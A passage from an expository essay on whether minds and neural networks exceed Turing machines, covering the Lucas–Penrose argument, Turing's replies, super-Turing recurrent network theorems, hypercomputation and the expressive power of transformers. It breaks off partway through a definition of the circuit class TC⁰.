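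It is much harder to tell whether the thesis covers the brain. Nobody can give a clerk the brain's weights, a rule for its rounding or a fixed order of operations, and it isn't clear that the brain has them. The argument that works for a language model therefore can't be made for a human mathematician.

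## Arguments that human thought goes beyond any algorithm

Some philosophers think they can prove that no set of rules could match a human mathematician. The best-known attempt starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas set it out in full in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument succeeds, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle.

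### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel coded formulas as numbers, which turned claims about what a system can prove into claims about whole numbers. For any formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. G is now called the Gödel sentence of F.

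Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine is an accurate model of a mathematician, so that it asserts exactly those statements of arithmetic that the mathematician could come to see as true.
2. The machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. Written out on paper, these are the rules and axioms of a formal system F, and everything the machine asserts is a theorem of F.
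3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. If it did, F could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G.
4. G is therefore true, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it.
5. The mathematician can follow steps 3 and 4, and so sees that G is true.
6. The machine can't assert G, so it is not an accurate model of the mathematician. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

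If an engineer responds by adding G to the machine's axioms, the new machine corresponds to a larger formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does so by some rule, and that rule is part of a formal system too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must commit to one machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

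Lucas's argument uses computability at step 2. For a program that asserts only what it has proved, this step is a theorem and doesn't need the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis has no bearing on step 5 either, because it covers only work that needs no insight, and Lucas claims that the mathematician has an insight. He needs another premise to show that people can do things no machine could.

### Knowing that one is consistent

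Steps 3 and 4 show only that if F is consistent, then G is true. A machine with the usual axioms of arithmetic can also prove that conditional. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F can't prove this if it is consistent. So the mathematician's only advantage over the machine is knowing that F is consistent.

Lucas spent much of his paper on this difficulty. He argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and not a settled policy. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He concluded that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. These are good reasons to believe that people try to be consistent, but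 they may not succeed. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how strong the premise is. His example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote, to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample. If there were a counterexample, the search would find it, and the ordinary axioms would then prove the hypothesis false, contradicting the added axiom. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. The same construction works for every claim that some search never succeeds, including every claim that some program never halts. So anyone who could tell, for every formal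 system, whether it is consistent could also solve the halting problem. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because no machine has it.

Perhaps people need to know the consistency of only one system, the one that models them. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sets out Penrose's argument that they can. We know that we are sound, meaning that our methods prove only truths, and we know that a formal system F captures our reasoning, so we know that F is sound. Chalmers grants that we are sound, but points out that a defender of AI can still hold that some sound system captures our powers and can't demonstrate its own soundness. In that case we could never know that this system captures our reasoning. This seems the right place to challenge the argument. A formal system that matched a human mathematician would presumably be enormous, and nobody could tell by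 reading its rules that they never lead to a falsehood.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture of 1951. He held that at least one of two claims must be true:

- No machine can produce exactly the mathematics that the human mind can prove.
- There are mathematical statements that the human mind can never prove or disprove.

"The human mind" here means an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and proves only truths. Suppose some machine produces exactly what this mathematician can prove. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the machine does not produce, so the mathematician can't prove it. The mathematician can't disprove it either, because it is true. So if the first claim is false, the second must be true.

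Gödel believed the first claim and rejected the second, but he did not think he could prove either position. He allowed that a machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition, provided that we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Copeland (2008) points out in *The Mathematical Objection* that to go further, Gödel would have needed Hilbert's conviction that people can in principle settle every mathematical question, which nobody has shown to be true.

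Later logicians made Gödel's caution precise. William Reinhardt wrote down axioms for truth and for what an idealised mathematician can prove. The axioms are generous, since this mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, however long. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system, and so is the claim that the mathematician can't know of any particular machine that it produces exactly what the mathematician can prove. But Reinhardt showed that the axioms are compatible with there being such a machine. Timothy Carlson then showed that they are even compatible with the mathematician knowing that there is one, without knowing which.

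Penrose's 1994 book contains a subtler argument meant to avoid the standard objections. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro replies that it seems to apply the notion of truth without restriction, even to sentences about truth. Unrestricted truth leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", so the argument's premises would be inconsistent. Copeland points out, and Penrose admits in the same book, that Penrose's main argument works almost unchanged against oracle machines, which are Turing machines connected to an imaginary device that answers some uncomputable question, such as whether any given program halts. Because the argument excludes every precisely specified mechanism, it doesn't show a limitation specific to computers.

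### Turing's replies

Turing knew this line of thought well before Lucas published it, and called it the mathematical objection. In a 1947 lecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes, he argued that mathematicians make blunders when they try out new techniques, so it is only fair to let a machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of none. The theorems imply that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

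A program can test for halting by running any program it is given for a million steps, then answering "halts" if that program has stopped and "never halts" if it hasn't. This tester always answers, and it may well be right most of the time. Turing's theorem implies only that it will sometimes be wrong, and a person who had to answer every such question would sometimes be wrong too.

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault, which an abstract machine can't have. An error of conclusion is a false statement produced by a machine that is working correctly, for example because it has generalised from too few cases. A clerk could do all of a language model's arithmetic correctly and still produce a false sentence, or two sentences that contradict each other. Lucas's argument requires the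 machine's statements to be consistent, and a language model's often aren't, even though the rules of its arithmetic may be.

Lucas answered that Gödel's theorem still applies to a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, because it applies to the statements the machine produces and never withdraws. He was partly right, since even if those final statements are all true, they leave out some truths of arithmetic. But the final statements need not be the theorems of any formal system. A program can list the theorems of a formal system, but there may be no program that lists the machine's final statements. So a person who wanted to outdo the machine would have to know that all its final statements were true, without any general way of finding out what they are.

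Turing's other reply concerned learning. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture from about 1951, he suggested that mistakes are unavoidable for a mind or machine that sometimes finds an entirely new method. He wanted machines that could learn from experience by altering their own instructions. In 1950 he had asked how a machine's rules can change if they describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Training a neural network changes its weights but not the procedure for changing them.

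A learning program is still a program, so any limit that applies to all programs, such as the halting theorem, applies to it too. Copeland quotes Gödel making this point about an imagined race of machines that improve over time. If the overall plan of their development is mechanical, "the whole race can be summarised in one machine".

Learning weakens the contrast between AI systems and people. On Copeland's reading, Turing thought that a mind at any one stage is equivalent to some Turing machine, and at a later stage to a different one. A mathematician who sees a truth that a given machine can't prove may therefore be equivalent to a different machine. Chance, teaching and experience can all help move a mind from one stage to the next. A neural network also gets its training text from outside, so its development does not follow from its initial program alone. Copeland leaves open whether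 the sequence of stages in a human mind is computable.

Turing's reply therefore removes one reason to think that machines must fall short of people, but it doesn't show that they can match people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by 1945 he was convinced that computable operations are enough for everything the brain does. Copeland doubts that this was a change of mind. Either way, this belief about brains didn't follow from his thesis about clerks.

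### Organisms and new uses for things

Other critics of AI argue from biology rather than logic. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that general intelligence depends on exploiting affordances, the opportunities and obstacles a situation presents to an agent with goals. A screwdriver, for example, can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance. They conclude that algorithms can't deal with affordances and that only organisms can find new ones.

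There may be no complete list of uses, but the argument also assumes that an algorithm can find only what someone has listed for it beforehand, which isn't true of algorithms in general. A three-line program can print every finite string of letters, one after another, and so will eventually print a description of every use that anyone could put into words. Picking out the useful ones is the hard part, and perhaps only a creature with needs of its own can do it. But that is a claim about where goals come from rather than a result about computability, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't imply it.

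Petters and Jung (2024), in a preprint on how far the Church–Turing thesis applies to cognitive science, also stress that a Turing machine leaves out features such as continual interaction with the world and working in real time. But they state that adding these features does not let a system compute any uncomputable function. If they are right, a robot may need such features to behave like an animal, and engineers can build them in.

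### Missing models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible. Unlike Lucas, they are strict materialists and don't rely on uncomputability. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they concede that a computer might be able to run a model of the brain if someone had one, but claim that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model. The brain is a complex system that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles.

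Landgrebe and Smith base their clearest argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5% per round, but a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90, and over many rounds almost every player's wealth falls towards zero. Machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

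But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the system will fail. A computer can easily predict the fate of players in this gamble, so non-ergodicity alone is not an obstacle, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example doesn't represent real complex systems. People also learn from a limited past and then face a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, but they need to show that machines can't have this ability. The argument also depends on the assumption that a machine can match an ability only by modelling the whole system that produces it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their brains, but chess has fixed rules, and the dispute is about whether open-ended tasks are different.

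### What only measurement can settle

Gödel's disjunction can be established without experiment, as can the result that every halting tester sometimes errs or fails to answer. But neither result identifies a practical task at which people succeed and a particular AI system must fail. Lucas called the question his machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". Nobody knows of a consistent formal system that captures the assertions of a language model with 10¹¹ parameters, so nobody has a Gödel sentence to test it with.

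Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that tests built from constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. In support, they cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, reported in February 2026. Some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory, which makes scores too high. OpenAI also found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests don't show that an ability is absent.

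Other figures that Landgrebe and Smith cite count against their prediction. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that draws on code kept from the public, leading models scored roughly 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the drop reflects the harder tasks, and systems that couldn't cope with unfamiliar material at all would have scored close to zero. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversations and busy streets lack the fixed rules of software and chess. Only tests of actual systems can show whether machines fail in those settings.

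## Proofs about recurrent networks and claims to exceed Turing machines

Lucas and Penrose claimed that people can do things no Turing machine can do. Some mathematicians have proved this of certain idealized neural networks. The theorems are correct, so whether they matter for real networks depends on their assumptions, especially about the numbers a network can store.

The theorems concern recurrent networks, in which neurons feed their outputs back into one another. The neurons all update together at each tick of a clock. A network without such loops takes an input of fixed size, but a recurrent network can read an input of any length, one symbol per tick, without needing more neurons. In the standard model, neuron i gets its next value from this formula:

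xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + bᵢu(t) + cᵢ)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the current values of the neurons, u is the current input, and the a's, b's and c's are fixed weights. The function σ replaces any total below 0 with 0 and any total above 1 with 1, and leaves totals in between unchanged.

### Neurons that are only on or off

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled the nervous system as a net of neurons that are either on or off. Each neuron switches on when the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold. Kleene showed in a 1956 paper that recurrent nets of this kind are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, traces the modern theory of finite automata back to this work on neurons.

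Ten on/off neurons have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of activity. That is enough to track whether an input of any length has contained an odd or even number of 1s, which takes only two patterns, but not to check whether a string of any length consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose we give the network one a, two a's, and so on up to 1,025 a's, restarting it each time. There are more strings than patterns, so two of the strings must leave the network in the same pattern. If these are the strings of 300 and 700 a's, the network must give the same answer when 300 b's follow either one, and one of those answers is wrong. A network with more on/off neurons can handle longer strings, but any fixed number of neurons will still fail on some.

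Allowing neurons to take graded values doesn't by itself remove this limit. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) point out in *Computational Power of Neural Networks* that if all the weights in the formula above are integers, the neurons only ever take the values 0 and 1, because the total is always an integer and σ turns every integer into 0 or 1. The network is therefore still a finite automaton.

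### A whole tape in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, allowed a recurrent network's weights and neuron values to be fractions of unlimited precision. They proved that for every Turing machine, there is such a network that computes the same function. The network has a fixed number of neurons, so it has to store the contents of the tape in the digits of their values.

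The proof treats the tape as two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols where one can only read the top symbol, remove it ("pop") or add a new one above it ("push"). One stack holds everything to the left of the machine's head and the other holds the rest, each with the symbol nearest the head on top. Moving the head one square means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. So it is enough to show that one neuron can hold a stack.

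Siegelmann and Sontag write the stack as a fraction in base four, using the digit 3 for the symbol 1 and the digit 1 for the symbol 0. A stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes 0.31 in base four, which is 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16. An empty stack is 0. If q is the value of the stack, each operation takes only a little arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | σ(5/4) = 1 |
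| Check that the stack isn't empty | σ(4q) | σ(13/4) = 1 |
| Pop | 4q − 2 × (top symbol) − 1 | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 61/64 |

Popping leaves 1/4, which is the code for a stack containing only 0, as it should be.

Encoding the stack in base four leaves a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top. Stacks with 0 on top have values of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, while those with 1 on top have values of at least 3/4. The formula for reading the top symbol works because no stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4. In ordinary binary, a 0 followed by a long run of 1s comes as close to 1/2 as we like, and a 1 followed by 0s is exactly 1/2, so no single formula of this kind could tell all such stacks apart.

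The network also has to pop a stack only when the machine's table calls for it. The obvious way is to multiply by a control signal c that is either 0 or 1, and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, who had described an earlier universal network, conjectured that such multiplications were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided them with this update:

new q = σ(σ(4q − 2 × (top symbol) + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c))

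When c is 1, the first inner term is the popped stack, and the second is 0 because q − 1 is negative. When c is 0, the first inner term is 0, because 4q is always less than 4, and the second is the old stack. In our example, c = 1 gives 1/4 + 0 and c = 0 gives 0 + 13/16.

The remaining neurons implement the Turing machine's transition table, a task that a finite automaton can do. The network takes four ticks for each step of the Turing machine, plus some time to read the input.

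Applying this construction to a universal Turing machine gives one network with fixed weights that can compute every computable function, given the right program as input. Siegelmann and Sontag first estimated that 1,058 neurons would be enough. In *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality*, Siegelmann and Margenstern (1999) report that the 1995 version of the proof needed 886, and that other researchers reduced this to 96 and then 25. Their own network has nine neurons, but these can multiply a value by on/off signals, and the network runs much more slowly than the machine it simulates.

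### The price in digits

Each symbol on the stack uses one digit in base four, or two bits of precision, so a neuron whose value has 64 bits can store at most 32 symbols. With 64 bits per neuron, the 886-neuron network has 56,704 bits of memory. That allows 2⁵⁶⁷⁰⁴ combinations of values, a finite number, so the network is again a finite automaton.

Rounding errors also grow quickly, because every pop multiplies the value by four. An error in the last of the 64 bits reaches 1/4 after 31 pops. This equals the gap between the values for stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

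One could reply that nobody can build the unlimited tape of Turing's machine either. This is a fair reply for a network in software, since a program can store numbers with as many digits as the computer's memory allows. It is much weaker for physical neurons, because storing more symbols in a neuron requires controlling it more precisely, while a tape only needs more squares of the same kind. To hold 100 symbols in a voltage, we would have to control it to about one part in 4¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰.

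Merrill raises two further doubts about how relevant the construction is to modern language processing. In the theorem, the network can run for as long as the calculation needs, but in practice recurrent networks usually run for a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Training also seems unlikely to find such a network, because a slight change in its weights ruins the encoding. This second point is Merrill's intuition and doesn't follow from the theorem, which establishes only that suitable weights exist.

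### Weights that contain the answers

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) allows the weights to be any real numbers, including irrational ones. These networks can do more than Turing machines; for example, they can solve the halting problem.

We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each one either halts or runs forever when it starts without any input. Let w be the number whose nth base-four digit after the point is 3 if program n halts and 1 if it doesn't. This is a definite number between 1/4 and 1. A network with w as one of its weights can find out whether program n halts by copying w into a stack neuron, popping it n − 1 times and reading the top symbol. It gives the right answer for every n, using only the operations in the table above.

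Nobody can build this network, because no program can print the digits of w. A program that did would solve the halting problem. To decide whether program n halts, the network looks up the answer in an infinite list instead of working it out, and whoever chose the weight must already have had the list.

Complexity theorists call this kind of help "advice". A machine with advice gets an extra string along with its input. The string may be uncomputable, but it must be the same for all inputs of the same length. If we write n as a row of n strokes, there is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to solve our version of the halting problem.

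Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with real weights can decide in polynomial time exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. A machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The length of the advice is limited in the same way. This class of problems is called P/poly, and it is larger than P, the class that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time without advice.

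Siegelmann and Sontag proved that such networks can do this much by using circuits made of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires an infinite family of circuits. They encoded each circuit's description as a string of digits and joined the strings into a single base-nine number, which they used as one of the network's weights. A fixed network of about 1,000 neurons can find the right circuit in this weight and run it.

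To prove that the networks can do no more than this, they showed that a network's output after T ticks depends only on roughly the first T bits of each weight, or some fixed multiple of T. A Turing machine that receives those bits as advice can do the same calculation. With exponential time, however, the network can read exponentially far into a weight, which can hold the answer to every question of every length, so each yes-or-no problem has a network that can decide it.

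Weights with endless digits do not by themselves let a network compute more than a Turing machine can. The digits of √2 never end or repeat, but a short program can calculate as many of them as we want. Balcázar and colleagues show that if programs can calculate all of a network's weights, the network computes only computable functions.

| Weights | Problems decided with no time limit | Problems decided in polynomial time |
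|---|---|---|
| Integers | those of finite automata | those of finite automata |
| Fractions | the computable ones | P |
| Computable real numbers | the computable ones | the computable ones in P/poly |
| Any real numbers | all | P/poly |

Some computable real numbers have digits that take an extremely long time to calculate. A network with such a number as a weight has these digits without calculating them, so it can be faster than any ordinary Turing machine. But it can't decide anything that a Turing machine couldn't decide eventually.

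Balcázar and colleagues also measured how much information the weights contribute. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print it. They used a version that also limits the printing time. If a constant number of bits is always enough to reconstruct the first n digits of a weight in polynomial time, the network can decide only problems in P. Networks whose weights need about n bits can decide every problem in P/poly. Between these extremes is an infinite hierarchy of classes, and networks in a higher class can decide problems that those in a lower class can't. In principle, several uncomputable weights add no power over one, because one weight can hold all their digits, interleaved.

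Sometimes very little advice is needed. Suppose we want to know which of the first 1,000 programs halt. If someone tells us how many do, we can run all 1,000 side by side until that many have stopped, and then we know that the rest never will. Any number from 0 to 1,000 fits into ten bits, so ten bits of advice are enough to answer all 1,000 questions, though the wait may be longer than any computable bound. But there is no general method for finding those ten bits.

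Martin Davis, who gave the halting problem its name, dismissed the whole subject of hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond Turing machines. He thought it came down to the observation that uncomputable inputs can produce uncomputable outputs. This seems right about where the power comes from, but it understates the theorems a little, since they establish exactly how much power each amount of information gives.

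Siegelmann and Sontag defend real-number weights as a model of physical systems. The behaviour of a circuit or a spring depends on constants such as resistance and stiffness, and nothing guarantees that these are computable numbers. But they concede that over any finite period, replacing the constants with fractions would give the same qualitative behaviour. People who use a machine to answer a question need the answer within a finite period. Even if the digits of some resistance were uncomputable, they would help only if they encoded the answers to our questions and we knew that they did.

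### What noise does

Siegelmann and Sontag note that their networks tolerate sufficiently small errors. The tolerable error depends on how long the network runs, because after T ticks the result may depend on about the first T bits of each weight. Each extra tick may therefore cut the tolerable error by half or more, but noise in a physical device doesn't shrink as the calculation gets longer.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied networks with this more realistic kind of noise in 1998. Siegelmann and Margenstern summarise this and related work as showing that a noisy network will typically be no stronger than a finite automaton. Roughly, this is because noise that blurs every value by some fixed amount leaves only a limited number of distinguishable values between 0 and 1, so the deeper symbols in a stack are lost.

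Common types of noise limit these networks even more. Maass and Sontag proved in 1999 that with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the networks can't even match all finite automata. They can recognise only patterns that depend on the last few symbols of the input. Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, so at every step there is some chance that it erases the network's memory of earlier input. Over a long enough input, the network can't reliably keep even the single bit needed to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Digital chips protect such a bit by constantly pushing each signal back to one of two levels, but this also erases anything stored in the finer digits and so rules out the extra power of real numbers.

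### Universal approximation is something else

The universal approximation theorems, which date from around 1990, establish in their standard form that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network without loops stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. This does not imply that neural networks can compute anything, although people sometimes say they can because they are "universal approximators". *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) discusses similar theorems for a type of recurrent network and places them in functional analysis rather than computability theory.

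A continuous function can be uncomputable. Let h(1/n) be 1/n if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and let h(0) be 0. This function is continuous from 0 to 1, so some network approximates it with an error of at most 1/1,000. For every n below 500, the two possible values of h(1/n) differ by more than 2/1,000, so we can tell from the network's output at 1/n whether program n halts.

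The network contains the answers for only 499 programs, as some finite table also does, so it does not solve the halting problem. Covering more programs requires a smaller error and therefore another network, usually a larger one. The theorem guarantees that each of these networks exists, but no program can produce them all. Universal approximation therefore describes a scaling family, and lookup tables can be described in the same way, whereas Turing-completeness in the sense of Siegelmann and Sontag describes what a single network can do with inputs of any length.

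### An endless line of language models

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, apply these ideas to language models and reach two very different results. The first concerns a fixed model, one that no longer changes after training. Its size and the precision of its weights are finite, so it has finitely many states. They conclude that it is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that also writes output, and that "No LLM is Turing complete".

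The equivalence is loose. Because a model's context window limits how much it can read, the paper outlines how to construct, for any transducer and any length n, a language model that imitates the transducer on inputs of up to n symbols. It also outlines how a model could simulate a Turing machine that uses at most k squares of tape. This model's vocabulary consists of snapshots of the entire tape, and its size grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 squares. Such a model is a lookup table, so the construction doesn't show how actual models work. The construction also leaves out external memory.

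Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use the first result to explain why language models handle ordinary text well. They correctly note that a finite automaton can handle any finite portion of a language, however complicated its grammar. They also use the result to explain why the models of the time were weak at simple arithmetic and planning. This second explanation is less convincing, because a pocket calculator also has finitely many states and is very good at arithmetic.

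Their second result is about what they call a lineage, an endless sequence of models in which each replaces the one before. A model may be replaced because it has run out of memory or because engineers have released a better one. They prove that lineages are equivalent to interactive Turing machines with advice, which are Turing machines that receive a stream of inputs and get more advice as the stream grows. Since such machines are more powerful than ordinary Turing machines, they call lineages "super-Turing" and suggest that generating knowledge is in general not an algorithmic process.

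In their proof, the extra information comes from advice. To simulate the lineage, the Turing machine receives a full description of each next model. The theorem doesn't restrict how the models are produced, so it includes lineages that follow no rule. For example, the nth model could store the correct answer to whether program n halts. If a program instead designs and trains every model from a fixed body of data, that program computes the whole lineage, so the lineage is not super-Turing.

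Real lineages lie in between, since they depend on engineers' choices and new training text from the world, and nobody has a program that predicts these. But any lineage that exists so far is a finite list of finite models, which a Turing machine can store. Whether an endless continuation would be uncomputable depends on the people and the world that supply the data, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen state that they do not mean that lineages can solve undecidable problems. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the word "super-Turing" much less interesting and leaves little support for the claim about knowledge.

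The Extended Church–Turing Thesis of their title, that interactive Turing machines with advice can model all effective information processing, has a similar weakness. If the advice can be any length, it can include a table of answers for all inputs of each length, so such a machine can compute any function on finite strings. No device that turns finite inputs into finite outputs, including a language model, could therefore have refuted the thesis.

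Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) had proved a comparable result about a single recurrent network whose weights change as it runs. If there is no constraint on how the weights change, the network has the same super-Turing power as one with fixed real weights. Cabessa and Strozecki report that this is true even if each changing weight is only ever 0 or 1. The successive values of one such weight form an endless string of bits, which can hold the same advice as the digits of w. Ordinary training does not give a network this power, because it changes the weights by a rule that a program carries out.

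### Random bits and interaction

Chance is another possible source of information. Fair coin tosses don't let a machine compute any new functions, but tosses of a biased coin can if the probability of heads is an uncomputable number. The machine can toss the coin many times to estimate this probability and read off its digits, which may contain advice.

Estimating the coin's bias from tosses is slow, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, so ten digits require around a million and twenty require around a trillion. A machine running in polynomial time can therefore obtain only a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This fits Cabessa and Strozecki's report that networks with fractional weights and such a random source decide the class BPP/log* in polynomial time.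 A machine for this class may toss fair coins, must be right with probability at least 2/3, and receives advice of logarithmic length. The uncomputable information comes from the coin's bias, and the random tosses only let the network estimate that bias.

From the late 1990s, the computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that interaction takes computers beyond Turing machines. Turing's machines receive their whole input at the start, whereas a modern system receives new inputs while it runs, and these may depend on its earlier outputs. They were right that a conversation isn't a function from one input to one output. But each reply by a program is a function of the conversation so far, and a Turing machine given the transcript can compute it. If a user tells a chatbot which programs halt, the chatbot can repeat the answers correctly, but they come from the user. The theorem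 about lineages is consistent with this, because Wiedermann and van Leeuwen compare lineages with interactive machines that have no advice and attribute the difference in power to the advice.

### Machines that finish infinitely many steps

Some proposed hypercomputers get the missing information by completing an infinite search, so they don't need advice. The best-known is the Zeno machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps. To solve the halting problem, it would simulate a program and switch on a lamp if the program halts. If the lamp is off after one second, the program never halts.

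Müller objects that this last inference has a gap. There is no last step, so the rules for the individual steps do not determine the machine's state after all of them. One could add a rule that the lamp stays as the machine left it, but a similar rule would let a machine print all the digits of π and then report whether the last one is odd, although π has no last digit. A defender can answer that the lamp changes at most once, so its final state is well defined even though the final digit of π isn't. Müller considers special rules for such cases and finds none satisfactory, but the defender seems to be right on this point, because a lamp that never switches on can only be left off.

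The physical objection is stronger. During the hundredth step, light would travel less than a millionth of the width of a proton, so no signal could cross even the smallest component. Müller lists the infinities that other proposals need, including infinite memory, infinitely small parts and infinitely precise measurement. Ordinary quantum computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, because a Turing machine can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly.

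Müller's list of proposals also includes a machine that anyone can build, named after the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Given a program, the machine prints "never halts" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts". It revises its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. This is possible because the machine doesn't have to indicate when its answer is final. Logicians call a problem limit-computable if a program can reach the answer in this way, with finitely many revisions and no signal that it has finished.

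## Proofs about transformers whose size grows with the input

Siegelmann and Sontag's proofs rely on recurrent networks that store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a few numbers. The proofs don't carry over to today's language models, which are transformers, because transformers have no internal loops and usually round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. But a transformer can write down intermediate results and read them back, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much computational power this adds.

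### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents each token of a text by a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe a layer as two operations:

- Attention moves information between positions. Fixed weights turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another's key gives a score, the scores determine weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.
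- A small network without loops, called the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. The software appends this token to the text and runs the model again. Any tokens the model writes before its answer form a chain of thought.

Real models use a formula called softmax, which makes each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. A token whose score is 2 higher than every other token's gets 79% of the weight if there are three tokens, but only 0.7% if there are a thousand. Most proofs avoid this dilution by assuming "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score and divides it equally if there is a tie. Many also let the precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to number the positions, since a thousand need 10 bits and a million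 need 20.

### What one pass can do

A layer processes all positions at once, since no position depends on another's result from the same layer. A longer input therefore adds parallel work, but the length of the longest chain of dependent steps stays at about the number of layers.

The class TC⁰ describes this kind of shallow parallel work. A problem is in TC⁰ if a family of circuits, one for each input length, solves it under these conditions:

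- The gates compute "and", "or", "not" or "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. Apart from "not", a gate may have any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length.
- The depth, meaning the longest path from an input to the output, is the same for every input length.

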